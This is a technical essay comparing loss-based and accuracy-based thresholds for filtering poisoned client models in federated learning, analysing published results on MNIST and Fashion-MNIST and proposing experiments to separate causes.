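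Two attackers who draw their noise from the same distribution will seldom differ that much, so the loss rule should usually exclude both. Attackers who use different methods may succeed without any coordination. Suppose one sends Gaussian noise with a loss of 430 and another sends a model whose parameters are all zero, with a loss of 2.30. The threshold is then about 55, so the all-zero model passes and receives 28% of the weight. The accuracy rule would exclude it because its accuracy is about 10%.

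Experiments in which every attacker behaves the same way are therefore a poor test for masking. Zhang and colleagues used two attackers in a network of twelve and describe one setting for each attack, which suggests that both attackers sent the same kind of model in each run. The decoy is still an untested possibility.

Only some replacements for the mean help. Kritharakis and colleagues split the losses into two clusters, starting from the lowest and highest values. In the decoy example, these are 0.4 and 400, so the loss of 5 falls into the low cluster with the honest models, and the server keeps the model that produced it. The damage is smaller than under equation 13 because the server gives all the models it keeps equal weights.

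Swamping, the reverse of masking, occurs when outliers make ordinary values look suspicious. Attackers can cause it by sending models that score well. If both attackers have a loss of 0.6, the mean loss falls to 0.875 and honest model 4, with a loss of 0.9, fails. It would have passed without the attackers. Swamping is limited under both rules because loss cannot fall below zero and accuracy cannot exceed one. In regression, where outliers can pull the fitted relationship in any direction, masking and swamping often occur together. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows both effects in 200 simulated cases, 20 of them outliers. A classical fit missed contaminated cases and flagged many clean ones, while a robust fit identified all the outliers and wrongly flagged very few other cases.

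But an outlier can be a correct measurement. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example of 47 stars, four giants tilt the fitted line so far that their own distances from it look ordinary. The giants' measurements are correct, but these stars belong to a different population. An honest client with unusual data is much like these stars, and a better outlier test alone will not distinguish it from an attacker.

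### Noise in a small sample

So far we have assumed that each model has one exact score. In practice, a client estimates the score from a limited number of examples, and the estimation error affects the two metrics differently.

If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For an accuracy of 0.70 and 100 examples, this is 0.046. The subtle attackers' accuracy of 0.74 is 0.04 above that of honest model 4, so an unlucky sample could easily reverse their order. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,100 examples. An honest client that scores models on a tenth of its 6,000 images uses 600 examples, which gives a standard error of 0.019.

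The client can compare models somewhat more reliably than these figures imply, because it tests them all on the same examples and a difficult sample tends to lower every score. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 0.74 and 0.70, with only the first correct on 7% of images and only the second correct on 3%. On a shared sample of 100 images, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of 0.031. With a separate sample of 100 images for each model, the standard error would be 0.063.

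Accuracy also changes in steps of 0.01 when there are 100 examples, so near the threshold a single prediction can determine whether a model gets any weight. Under the crude attack, honest model 5 has 55 correct predictions and fails. One more correct prediction would raise its accuracy to 0.56 and the threshold to 0.555, so the model would pass with a weight of 15%.

Loss changes smoothly and uses more of the information in each prediction than accuracy does. Suppose two models classify every image correctly, but one gives the right class a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Both have perfect accuracy, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. This finer scale helps most when models differ only slightly.

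*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tests defences that reject clients' models by their effect on the error rate or the loss. In its experiments, the server receives 100 models, 20 of them malicious, and has 100 validation images. For each client, the server builds the global model with and without that client's model and measures how much including it raises the error rate or the loss. It then removes the 20 models that raise it most. Leaving out one model in a hundred may not change any predictions on 100 images, so many honest and malicious models could tie on the error rate. Exact ties in the loss are much less likely, which may be one reason why rejection by loss did about as well as rejection by error rate or much better.

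A few confident mistakes can account for most of a model's loss, which is the disadvantage of using loss as the score. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.82 on 98% of images, for a loss of 0.2 each, and makes a confident mistake on the other 2%, for a loss of 10 each. Its true average loss is about 0.40, and half of that comes from the 2%. A random sample of 100 images has about a 13% chance of containing none of these mistakes, which gives a measured loss of 0.20, and about a 14% chance of containing four or more, which gives a measured loss of at least 0.59. Going from no mistakes to four nearly triples the measured loss but lowers accuracy only from 1.00 to 0.96.

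For this model, the standard error on 100 images is 0.14 for the loss, about a third of the loss itself, and 0.014 for the accuracy. The relative precision of the two metrics therefore depends on how the losses are distributed over the examples. Loss is more sensitive than accuracy when a model's mistakes are made with low confidence, but it is noisier when mistakes are rare and made with high confidence.

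More scoring data reduces the noise in both scores, but slowly. Kritharakis and colleagues state that, under suitable assumptions, the gap $\delta$ between loss on the scoring data and true loss is of the order of $1/M_S$, where $M_S$ is the number of trusted examples. This looks too optimistic, because the error of an average of $M_S$ independent values ordinarily shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M_S}$. Halving the error then takes four times as many examples, rather than the twice as many that a $1/M_S$ rate implies.

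### When loss and accuracy disagree

In the example with six honest models, higher loss always goes with lower accuracy, but real models need not follow this pattern. When a ten-class model classifies an image correctly, it assigns the correct class a probability of at least one tenth, so the loss is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. When it is wrong, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The average loss is therefore at least 0.69 times the error rate.

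A model with a low loss must therefore have fairly high accuracy. If its loss is 0.1, it can be wrong on at most 14% of examples. But a model with a high loss can still be accurate, because a single misclassified example can have a loss of any size.

In an extreme case, Li and colleagues designed an attack against their own defence, ClippedClustering, which limits the size of each update, groups updates by direction and averages the largest group. The attackers chose updates that would stay in this group while pointing as far as possible from the correct direction. With 15% of the clients malicious, skewed MNIST data and one gradient step per round, the global model's test loss rose to at least 100,000 after 4,000 rounds (the graph cuts off larger values), but its accuracy was still 92%.

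They explain that the attack greatly changed the probabilities but not which class had the highest one. The 92% of images that the model classified correctly each had a loss of at most 2.30, so the other 8% must have had an average loss of at least 1.25 million. This model would have scored well under an accuracy rule. These figures come from the global model after training had diverged, not from a client's model that the server was evaluating, but they show that one score may be a poor guide to the other.

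Loss and accuracy can also diverge in ordinary training, though much less. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a network's loss on its training images fell from 1.81 to 0.16. Its loss on validation images was lowest around the fourth to sixth pass over the data, then rose to 1.13. Between the sixth and ninth pass, validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%. The network was making about as many mistakes, but with more confidence. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) similarly reports that by the end of training with cross-entropy, networks often assigned nearly 100% confidence to their predictions, including wrong ones.

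More confidence can raise the loss even if accuracy improves. A two-class model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. If it raises that probability to 0.99 without changing its predictions, the loss becomes 0.93. Its accuracy would have to rise to 89% to bring the loss back to 0.50. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives this kind of break-even point for perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and finds that many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by more than five to ten percentage points to keep perplexity from rising.

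Loss can also worsen for a long time while accuracy improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that autoregressive language models, which predict text one piece at a time, kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had begun to rise. A multiple-choice score depends only on which answer has the lowest loss, and the gap in loss between right and wrong answers continued to widen.

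Models trained by federated learning can also be overconfident. *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* (2024) found this in models trained with federated averaging on non-IID CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data, even when training included methods meant to correct it. An honest model can therefore have acceptable accuracy but a suspiciously high loss. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used softmax regression, which has far fewer parameters than these networks, so their results may understate the problem for larger models.

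Attackers could exploit the difference in the other direction, by sending a harmful model that keeps a high accuracy. Multiplying all the parameters of a softmax-regression model by 100 multiplies every logit by 100 and leaves their order unchanged, so the accuracy stays the same. In a network without a server, an attacker receives its neighbours' models, so it can do this without any data of its own. Suppose a single attacker joins the six honest clients, copies the model with an accuracy of 0.90 and multiplies its parameters by 100. The mean accuracy is 0.733, and equation 14 gives the scaled copy a weight of 26%. The receiving client's new model is then about 26 times the copied one, plus a small contribution from the rest.

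The attack hardly lowers the client's accuracy on its own scoring data, which may be why it would be difficult to notice. But it outweighs what the other honest neighbours have learned, and it makes further learning very slow, because a normal training step barely changes parameters that are 26 times their usual size. The loss rule would probably catch it. If the original model misclassified a tenth of the images, and the correct class's logit on those images was on average 1 below the highest, the attack widens that gap to 100. The average loss over all the images is then about 10, well above the threshold of 2.3.

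## What the direct comparisons found

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss rule (equation 13) and the accuracy rule (equation 14) in the same network against the same attacks. The loss rule did better when the honest clients' data were strongly skewed, and the two rules performed about equally on IID data. The result is hard to interpret because the accuracy threshold in the LPE-TSR paper performed almost as well under the same kind of skew as without it.

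### The side-by-side test

In the network of ten honest clients and two attackers described earlier, the honest clients trained softmax regression on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST for 3,000 rounds. In each round, each took one step on a batch of 32 images at a learning rate of 0.01, so a client with 6,000 images made 16 passes over its data. The data were either IID, split by Dirichlet sampling with $\alpha$ at 1.0 or 0.1, or split by LabelSkew(4), which gives each client four classes. Each score is averaged over four runs with different random seeds.

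Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules only in a plot, so there are no exact scores for the accuracy rule. In the first version of the paper, they write that loss "obviously outperforms" accuracy at Dirichlet 0.1 and LabelSkew(4), and that the two perform nearly the same on IID data and at Dirichlet 1.0. In the revised version, they count Dirichlet 1.0 as a win for loss too. At that setting most clients still have examples of nearly every class, so any gap should be small, and averaging four runs may not be enough to detect it.

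### The loss rule against other defences

The loss rule's scores are available in full. The table gives its accuracy as reported in the first version of the paper, then the best accuracy among five other defences: the median, Krum, multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and Flame, a 2022 defence designed against backdoors.

| Dataset and attack | IID | Dirichlet 1.0 | Dirichlet 0.1 | LabelSkew(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
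| MNIST, Gaussian | 90.5 / 92.5 | 90.1 / 90.5 | 77.3 / 82.2 | 82.7 / 73.1 |
| MNIST, sign flipping | 92.5 / 92.4 | 89.3 / 91.3 | 88.2 / 87.3 | 89.6 / 89.5 |
| MNIST, ALIE | 92.2 / 92.4 | 89.8 / 91.3 | 71.1 / 87.8 | 88.6 / 89.5 |
| *MNIST, plain averaging, no attack* | 92.3 | 91.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 81.6 / 82.5 | 79.8 / 82.1 | 74.3 / 68.1 | 75.7 / 73.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping | 84.3 / 84.2 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 77.2 | 82.0 / 81.3 |
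| Fashion-MNIST, ALIE | 84.3 / 84.1 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 62.3 / 80.6 | 81.9 / 81.3 |
| *Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging, no attack* | 82.0 | 82.4 | 73.9 | 69.5 |

The loss rule has the highest score in 11 of the 24 attacked settings, Flame in seven and the trimmed mean in four. The loss rule leads most often at LabelSkew(4), in five of six settings, and never leads at Dirichlet 1.0. Some of its leads are tiny, such as the one of less than 0.03 percentage points over Flame under sign flipping on IID Fashion-MNIST. The largest is 9.6 points, under the Gaussian attack on MNIST with LabelSkew(4). Its worst results come from ALIE at Dirichlet 0.1, where it trails Flame by 17 points on MNIST and 18 on Fashion-MNIST.

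The revised version has new scores and adds BALANCE to the comparison. It claims that the loss rule is best in a majority of the 24 settings, but in its table the loss rule is best in only four, while BALANCE is best in eight and Flame in six.

BALANCE, the method of Fang and colleagues, needs no scoring data. A client accepts a neighbour's model $w_j$ if its distance from the client's own model $w_i$ is small enough:

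$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|w_i\| ,$$

where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. With their default values, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the permitted distance falls from 30% of the length of the client's own parameter vector to 11% by the end of training. The client then averages the accepted models and mixes the result half and half with its own. In their test on MNIST with three classes per client, the worst client's error rate was 0.10 without an attack and at most 0.14 under any of seven attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran BALANCE with different parameter values, so their scores for it may not show it at its best.

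Under ALIE on Fashion-MNIST, the revised scores at Dirichlet 0.1 are 59.14% for the loss rule and 78.72% for BALANCE. With LabelSkew(4), the loss rule has the highest score, 81.97%. Both splits are strongly skewed, so skew alone cannot explain the difference of nearly 23 points between the loss rule's two scores. One possible reason is that Dirichlet sampling also makes the clients' datasets unequal in size. A client with few images has little data to score models on, and equation 13 does not factor in how much data a neighbour trained on. Honest updates may also vary more at Dirichlet 0.1, which would make ALIE's malicious updates harder to detect.

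### Scores that should agree but do not

Comparisons within one row of the table above are probably fair, but comparisons between rows are not, as Krum's scores show. Krum should never choose the Gaussian noise, which lies very far from every honest model, and it should avoid a sign-flipped model ten times the normal size almost as easily. If Krum avoids the attackers under both attacks, two runs with the same seed and data should end with similar accuracy.

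On IID MNIST, Krum scored 90.161% under all three attacks. But with LabelSkew(4), it scored 57.5% under the Gaussian attack and 81.5% under sign flipping, and multi-Krum scored 61.4% and 89.5%. Something other than the attack probably changed between these runs, perhaps how the classes were divided among the clients.

The no-attack reference raises the same doubt. On Fashion-MNIST with LabelSkew(4), the loss rule scored 12.5 points higher under sign flipping than plain averaging did with no attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute results like this to a beneficial effect of noise during training. But multi-Krum, which does not use loss, was 11.8 points above the reference in the same setting. Either the reference run's data split differed in difficulty from those of the attacked runs, or plain averaging is a poor upper limit for accuracy on skewed data.

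Plain averaging also gets odd scores under ALIE, 9.800% on MNIST and 10.000% on Fashion-MNIST, whatever the split. A model that put every image in the first class would get exactly these scores, because 980 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are zeros and the Fashion-MNIST test set has 1,000 images of each of its ten classes. Software often makes such predictions once a model's parameters have overflowed.

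This pattern almost certainly means that Zhang and colleagues tested the models on the full test sets. If they had tested each client on its own classes, the average would have changed between splits.

The pattern also suggests that their version of ALIE was much cruder than the name implies. Li and colleagues found that ALIE hardly affected plain averaging on IID MNIST, and in the LPE-TSR paper it lowered plain averaging's score on the Spambase spam-detection dataset only from 93.48% to 92.63%. In this comparison, it destroyed the averaged model on every split. But Krum and multi-Krum each have exactly the same scores under ALIE as under sign flipping on all four Fashion-MNIST splits, which suggests that both rules excluded the attackers' updates in every round.

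### An accuracy threshold that lost almost nothing

In the LPE-TSR paper, Zhang and colleagues tested an accuracy threshold in the same kind of network, again with softmax regression on Fashion-MNIST. In the non-IID runs, each client held four classes, and plain averaging without an attack reached 82.27%. The accuracy rule reached 82.20% under each of the Gaussian, sign-flipping and all-zero attacks, and 81.12% under ALIE. It scored below a rival only under ALIE, where the trimmed mean reached 81.85%.

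The scores were identical under three different attacks, as one would expect if the rule excluded the attackers every time. A second experiment, on Spambase with 100 honest clients and ten attackers, combined the rule with training on deliberately perturbed data. Accuracy was 92.89% without an attack and between 92.11% and 92.60% under the four attacks. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to 54.35% under the Gaussian attack and 52.55% under sign flipping.

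On the face of it, this contradicts the later finding that accuracy is the weaker metric under skew. But the two papers report very different scores even for rules that use no threshold. The next table compares them on Fashion-MNIST with four classes per client, using the first version of DFedReweighting:

| Rule and attack | LPE-TSR paper | DFedReweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 82.27 | 69.50 |
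| Median, Gaussian | 82.01 | 68.50 |
| Median, sign flipping | 74.62 | 53.37 |
| Trimmed mean, Gaussian | 82.15 | 69.32 |
| Trimmed mean, sign flipping | 73.20 | 70.89 |
| Krum, Gaussian | 81.83 | 60.57 |
| Krum, sign flipping | 81.83 | 80.08 |

Every rule did better in the LPE-TSR experiments. Without attackers, skew lowered plain averaging's score by 0.05 percentage points there, compared with 12.5 in DFedReweighting. The revised DFedReweighting paper reports a no-attack score of 71.88%, which narrows the difference between the papers only slightly. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how the clients trained and is little evidence about the threshold.

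The clearest difference in training is length. The LPE-TSR clients trained for 10,000 rounds, with a learning rate that started at 0.81 and decayed. Their learning rates add up to about 160 over the run, compared with 30 for DFedReweighting's 3,000 rounds at 0.01. Longer training gives knowledge of each class more time to spread through the network. By the end, an honest neighbour's model may do well even on classes its owner does not hold, in which case excluding a few honest models does little harm. If so, the advantage of loss over accuracy in DFedReweighting may be partly due to stopping early.

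LPE-TSR's softmax weights also favour the most accurate models more strongly than equation 14 does. This matters less when the models have similar accuracy, since a lead of two percentage points multiplies a model's weight by only 1.22. Different test data are an unlikely explanation. In the LPE-TSR paper, Krum scored exactly 10.00% under the all-zero attack on non-IID data, which suggests that its experiments also used the complete Fashion-MNIST test set.

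DFedReweighting leaves out the all-zero attack, although it could be the hardest of the four for the loss rule. Two all-zero models, each with a loss of 2.30, pass the mean threshold whenever the honest models' average loss is at least 2.30. This can happen on skewed data, because an honest neighbour's model that was trained without a client's classes may misclassify them with high confidence, which produces a high loss.

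### Earlier tests of error rate and loss

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020) isolates the metric better than either of these papers. It compares rejection by error rate with rejection by loss, using 100 validation images on the server. Under either metric, the server removes the 20 most harmful of 100 models, then combines the rest with Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. A third defence, the union, removes every model that either of the other two would remove.

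The experiment used logistic regression on MNIST, and each score is an average over 50 trials. The skew was moderate: about half of each client's images came from one class. Twenty clients were malicious, and they knew only one another's models before the attack. They estimated which way the global model would move and designed models to push it the other way, tailoring them to either Krum or the trimmed mean. The table gives the global model's error rate:

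| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No rejection | By error rate | By loss | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

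Rejection by loss did much better than rejection by error rate in two of the six rows. When the attack targeted the trimmed mean, rejection by loss returned the trimmed mean and the median to the error rates they had without an attack, 0.12 and 0.13. Rejection by error rate barely helped the trimmed mean and made the median worse than no rejection. In the other four rows, the error rates under the two methods differ by at most 0.04.

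Neither metric was reliable against the attack designed for Krum. With Krum as the aggregation rule, the error rate stayed at 0.48 or higher under every defence, compared with 0.14 when nobody attacked. With the trimmed mean or the median, every form of rejection raised the error. According to the paper, the defences may have removed honest models. But when nobody attacked, they removed at least 20 honest models and the error rate stayed the same to two decimal places. The removals probably did harm under attack because malicious models remained. If all 20 malicious models remain and 20 honest ones are removed, the malicious share rises from 20% to 25%.

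This experiment matters for the later comparison because the server removed the same number of models under both metrics and treated the rest identically. The server used only the ranking, so extreme losses could not raise a threshold. The advantage of loss in the two rows must therefore come from a better ranking of the models, at least for this attack and validation set. The validation images were a random sample of the test set, so they covered all ten classes, unlike the scoring data of a client that has only four classes.

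Later work also favours loss-based methods, with qualifications. *FedVal* (2023) describes loss-based rejection as one of the stronger defences against poisoning, but criticises it for requiring an advance estimate of how many clients may be malicious. A mean threshold avoids that requirement. In a study of backdoor attacks, *FLShield* (2023) reports that a loss-based metric can identify stealthy poisoning that an accuracy-based metric misses. Backdoor attacks can shift a model's probabilities without changing many of its ordinary predictions.

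### Why loss may have come out ahead

The simplest explanation for the result in DFedReweighting is that the attackers' enormous losses inflated the mean, as in the earlier example of a crude attack. Every honest model may then have passed the loss threshold, while the accuracy threshold excluded the weakest ones. On IID data, the excluded models have learned much the same as the others, so the client loses little. Under skew, one of them may be the client's only source of information about a class. This would explain why the loss rule led under skew and tied on IID data.

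The Gaussian results fit this explanation well. A rule that excludes both attackers and keeps every honest model should do roughly as well as plain averaging without an attack. The loss rule scored within three percentage points of that baseline in seven of the eight Gaussian settings. In the eighth, Fashion-MNIST with LabelSkew(4), it scored 6.2 points higher.

Further support comes from UBAR, a defence that Fang and colleagues tested in a network without a server. Each client first selects the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then keeps only those with a lower loss than its own model, so attackers' losses cannot raise the threshold. On MNIST with three classes per client, the worst client's error rate was 0.42 even without an attack, compared with 0.10 for plain averaging. With milder skew, where about 80% of a client's images came from one class, UBAR's error was 0.14. A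 strict loss threshold therefore does not protect honest clients with unusual data. The selection by distance may have contributed to the errors, since it also disadvantages such clients.

The main objection to the inflated-mean explanation is that Zhang and colleagues say the loss rule keeps its advantage under ALIE, which should produce models with ordinary losses. But the version they ran may have produced much higher losses than ALIE is supposed to, judging by its effect on plain averaging. The loss rule also scored exactly 82.616% under both sign flipping and ALIE on Fashion-MNIST at Dirichlet 1.0. Unless this is a copying error, the rule probably kept the same honest models under both attacks, which would be likely if ALIE also raised the threshold above all the honest models' losses.

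At Dirichlet 0.1, by contrast, the loss rule scored 17 points lower under ALIE than under sign flipping on both datasets, while Krum's score did not change. Perhaps the ALIE models had lower losses here, so the rule accepted some of them or the threshold fell far enough to exclude honest models. The scores are not enough to tell which. An inflated mean may explain much of the ALIE result, but this is a conjecture until someone records the losses.

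The weights within the retained set could also explain the 6.2-point gain on Fashion-MNIST. Equation 13 gives more weight to high-loss models, which often add knowledge of other classes when client data is skewed, and the test set contains all ten classes. In the other Gaussian settings, the loss rule did about as well as plain averaging, so the weights seem to have made little difference there.

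The choice of test data may also favour the loss rule. A client that needs to recognise only its own four classes has less use for its neighbours' knowledge of the other six, so a stricter threshold might do no harm. Zhang and colleagues tested each client on data like its own in their fairness experiments, which had no attackers. On LabelSkew(4), softmax weights based on accuracy at temperature 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 95.4% on MNIST and 92.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 85.4% and 75.3% for plain averaging. The variance of accuracy across clients fell from 107 to 4 on MNIST and from 184 to 16 on Fashion-MNIST, in squared percentage points.

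These results show that favouring models that fit a client's own data can work very well when the test data has the same skew. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper says the weights were based on accuracy on the client's local test set. If that is correct, the clients chose their weights using the same images that produced the final result. The experiments used no threshold, so they do not show how equation 14 would have performed on local tests.

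Finally, loss may be the better score because it reflects small differences that do not change any predictions. The 2020 experiment supports this for subtle attacks. It explains the advantage under Gaussian noise and sign flipping less convincingly, since accuracy should also separate models corrupted by those attacks from reasonably trained ones. The inflated mean is probably the main cause under those two attacks, but nobody has tested this directly.

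### An experiment to separate the causes

The easiest first step would be to run both rules on LabelSkew(4) without attackers, so that no extreme loss could raise the threshold. If the loss rule still led by as much as before, an inflated mean could not be the main reason for its lead.

The attacked networks already allow a similar comparison, between honest clients with and without an attacking neighbour. With a connection probability of 0.7, an honest client has a 9% chance of having no attacking neighbours, a 42% chance of having one and a 49% chance of having two. If an inflated mean helps the loss rule, clients without an attacking neighbour should keep fewer honest models than the rest. Few clients would be in this group, and bad models could still reach them through other clients, so the comparison would need many random networks.

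A full experiment would change one part of the rules at a time and keep the data splits, network and random seeds fixed. It needs eight variants, made by combining three choices:

- the score is loss or accuracy;
- the threshold is the mean of all the scores or the mean of the honest models' scores alone;
- the retained models get proportional weights, as in equations 13 and 14, or equal weights.

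An experimenter knows who the attackers are and can compute the honest mean, though a real client could not. Using that mean as the threshold removes the attackers' influence on it and changes nothing else. If the advantage of loss disappears with this threshold, the inflated mean caused it. If it disappears with equal weights, it came from equation 13's preference for high-loss models. If it remains after both changes, that would be good evidence that loss itself is the better metric.

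Even then, the two rules might keep different numbers of models. Another pair of runs could follow the 2020 design and keep the same number under each score. A median threshold would have nearly the same effect, since about half the models lie on each side of it. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) already combines accuracy with a median. It measures how much each update changes accuracy on 1,000 shared examples, then compares that change with the median change for that round.

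Testing every final model on both the full test set and the client's own classes would show whether the choice of test data affects the comparison, without any extra training. The experimenter should also record each round's threshold, the number of honest models that pass and the attackers' total weight. For ALIE, the attackers' losses would show whether the attack was subtle. Softmax regression on these images has only 7,850 parameters, so it should be practical to use many more than four seeds and continue some runs to 10,000 rounds to see whether the gap closes.

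## When honest clients with skewed data are excluded

A mean threshold excludes honest clients even when nobody attacks. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one model scores worse than the mean and gets weight zero. In the earlier example with six honest models, the mean loss is 0.967, so the loss rule drops models 5 and 6. The mean accuracy is 0.705, so the accuracy rule drops those two and model 4, whose accuracy is 0.70.

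The number of models that fail depends on how the scores are distributed, not on how good the models are. If the scores lie symmetrically around their mean, about half fail. Suppose eight clients with IID data send models with accuracies between 91.8% and 92.2%. These differences are mostly noise, but the accuracy rule drops every model below the average, probably three to five of the eight. This does the client little harm. Under label skew, a model's score depends largely on which classes its owner holds, so the same clients tend to fail in every round.

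### Loss and accuracy, class by class

Let $q_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the scoring data, and let $\ell_c$ and $a_c$ be a model's average loss and accuracy on images of that class. The two scores are then

$$\text{loss} = \sum_c q_c\, \ell_c, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sum_c q_c\, a_c .$$

Knowing a class that is absent from the scoring data doesn't improve either score. An honest client's model usually has a low $\ell_c$ on the classes in that client's data, but $\ell_c$ can be very high on the others. If a client has no 7s, every training step pushes down the probability of "7", because "7" is never the right answer.

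Consider a client that holds four of the ten digits in equal numbers, and a neighbour that trained on only two of those four. Suppose the neighbour's model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 on the two shared classes and 0.01 on the other two. Its loss on the client's data is

$$\tfrac12 (-\ln 0.9) + \tfrac12 (-\ln 0.01) \approx 0.05 + 2.30 \approx 2.36 .$$

An attacker's all-zero model gives every digit a probability of 0.1, so its loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The honest model's loss is slightly higher, so loss wrongly ranks it below a model that has learned nothing. The honest model's accuracy is about 0.5. The all-zero model's accuracy depends on how the software breaks ties. If ties always go to one digit, its accuracy is 0.25 when the client holds that digit and zero otherwise, so accuracy correctly ranks the honest model higher.

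This happens because loss depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities, which a single value near zero greatly reduces. For the honest model the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.095$, just under the 0.1 of the all-zero model. The example is close to the break-even point. If the probability on the two unseen classes were 0.02, the honest model's loss would be 2.01, lower than the all-zero model's. If that probability were 0.001, the loss would be 3.51.

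Longer local training tends to lower that probability. The clients in Zhang and colleagues' study took only one gradient step between averages, so their models were probably less lopsided than this one. Clients that make several passes over their own data each round would produce models closer to it.

The same assumptions can be used to work out how the thresholds affect all of a client's neighbours. Each of the client's four classes that a neighbour lacks raises the neighbour's loss by 1.125 and lowers its accuracy by 25 percentage points. When every client holds four digits chosen at random, two clients share 1.6 digits on average, and 88% of pairs share two or fewer. Suppose the client has six honest neighbours, of whom one shares three digits with it, three share two, and two share one. The client's own model has a loss of 0.105 and an accuracy of 100%.

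| Attackers among the neighbours | Loss threshold | Honest neighbours kept by loss | Accuracy threshold | Honest neighbours kept by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 1 of 6 | 0.536 | 1 of 6 |
| Two all-zero models | 2.22 | 1 of 6 | 0.472 | 4 of 6 |
| Two models of Gaussian noise | 97 | 6 of 6 | 0.439 | 4 of 6 |

Both rules exclude the attackers in every row. Without attackers, they also exclude the same five honest neighbours, because in this simplified case both scores change in proportion to the number of shared digits. When attackers send Gaussian noise, the loss rule readmits all five and keeps more honest models than the accuracy rule. When they send all-zero models, the accuracy rule keeps more, because the accuracy threshold falls enough to readmit the three neighbours that share two digits. The loss threshold hardly moves, since the loss of an all-zero model lies within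 the honest range.

A small change in the neighbourhood makes the loss rule much more vulnerable to the all-zero attack. If the neighbour that shares three digits shared only one, the loss threshold would rise to 2.47. Both all-zero models would then pass and receive 39% of the weight under equation 13. The accuracy rule would still exclude them.

### Who holds the scoring data

A client that scores models on its own data favours neighbours with similar data, while a server that scores them on equally many examples of every class does not. If each honest client has examples of only four digits and its model behaves as above, every honest model has a loss of 2.81 and an accuracy of 0.40 on the balanced set, whichever digits it was trained on.

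The balanced set does not fix the ranking problem, because all those honest models have a higher loss than an all-zero model. With ten honest clients and two all-zero attackers, the mean loss is 2.72, so the loss rule excludes all ten honest clients and gives the attackers all the weight. The mean accuracy is 0.35, so the accuracy rule excludes both attackers and gives the honest clients all the weight. The loss rule fails in this way only when honest models give unseen digits a probability below about 0.023.

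A balanced set also favours clients that hold many classes. A client with eight digits would have a loss of 1.01, compared with 4.16 for a client with one. The one-digit client may be the only source of its digit, but it will almost certainly fail a mean threshold if the other clients hold several digits each.

*FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) excludes no clients. The server measures each model's loss on a balanced set of 1,000 examples and weights the model by the inverse of that loss. In the example, the client with one digit would still get about a quarter of the weight of the client with eight. The accuracy comparison included no attackers. With 100 clients, ten participating per round, and Dirichlet sampling at $\alpha = 0.1$, this weighting reached 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.0% for federated averaging. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the gain was 1.5 points.

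Some of that gain may not come from measuring loss. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the clients held between 14 and 1,409 examples each, so federated averaging gave some clients a hundred times the weight of others. FedLBW ignores dataset size, and weighting all clients equally might have produced part of the improvement. Kundroo and colleagues did not test that baseline.

The server's set is much less useful if it lacks a class. Suppose it contains every digit except 7, and four of the ten honest clients hold 7s along with three other digits. On this set, those four clients' models have a loss of 3.11 and an accuracy of 0.33, while the other six have a loss of 2.61 and an accuracy of 0.44. The means are 2.81 and 0.40, so both rules exclude all four clients that hold 7s. The new global model then comes entirely from clients that have no 7s. An attacker could also send a model that misclassifies every 7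 without changing its loss or accuracy on the server's set.

*BOBA* (2022), a defence designed for label skew, explicitly requires the server to have some data from every class. The server computes one gradient per class. An honest client's expected gradient is a mix of these gradients, weighted by the share of each class in the client's data. The server can therefore estimate the shares and discard clients whose estimates are impossible, such as negative shares. An honest client that holds only 7s can pass this test because a 100% share is possible. If the server had no 7s of its own, it couldn't compute the gradient it needs to describe that client.

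A third possibility is to score each model on data from the client that trained it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called BRCA, in which every client gives the server a small part of its private data, as little as 1%. BRCA measures the model's loss on that data, combines the result with the score from a detector of unusual parameters, and excludes clients whose combined score is below the mean. An honest client's model should do well on that client's classes, whatever they are, so in the ten-digit example every honest client's model would have a loss of 0.105.

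This removes the effect of skew on the score, but clients give up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, and an attacker supplies both the model and the examples used to test it. A label-flipping attacker could supply examples with flipped labels and score well. The experiments did not test this attack, because their attackers trained normally and then corrupted the result with a constant value, a sign flip or noise.

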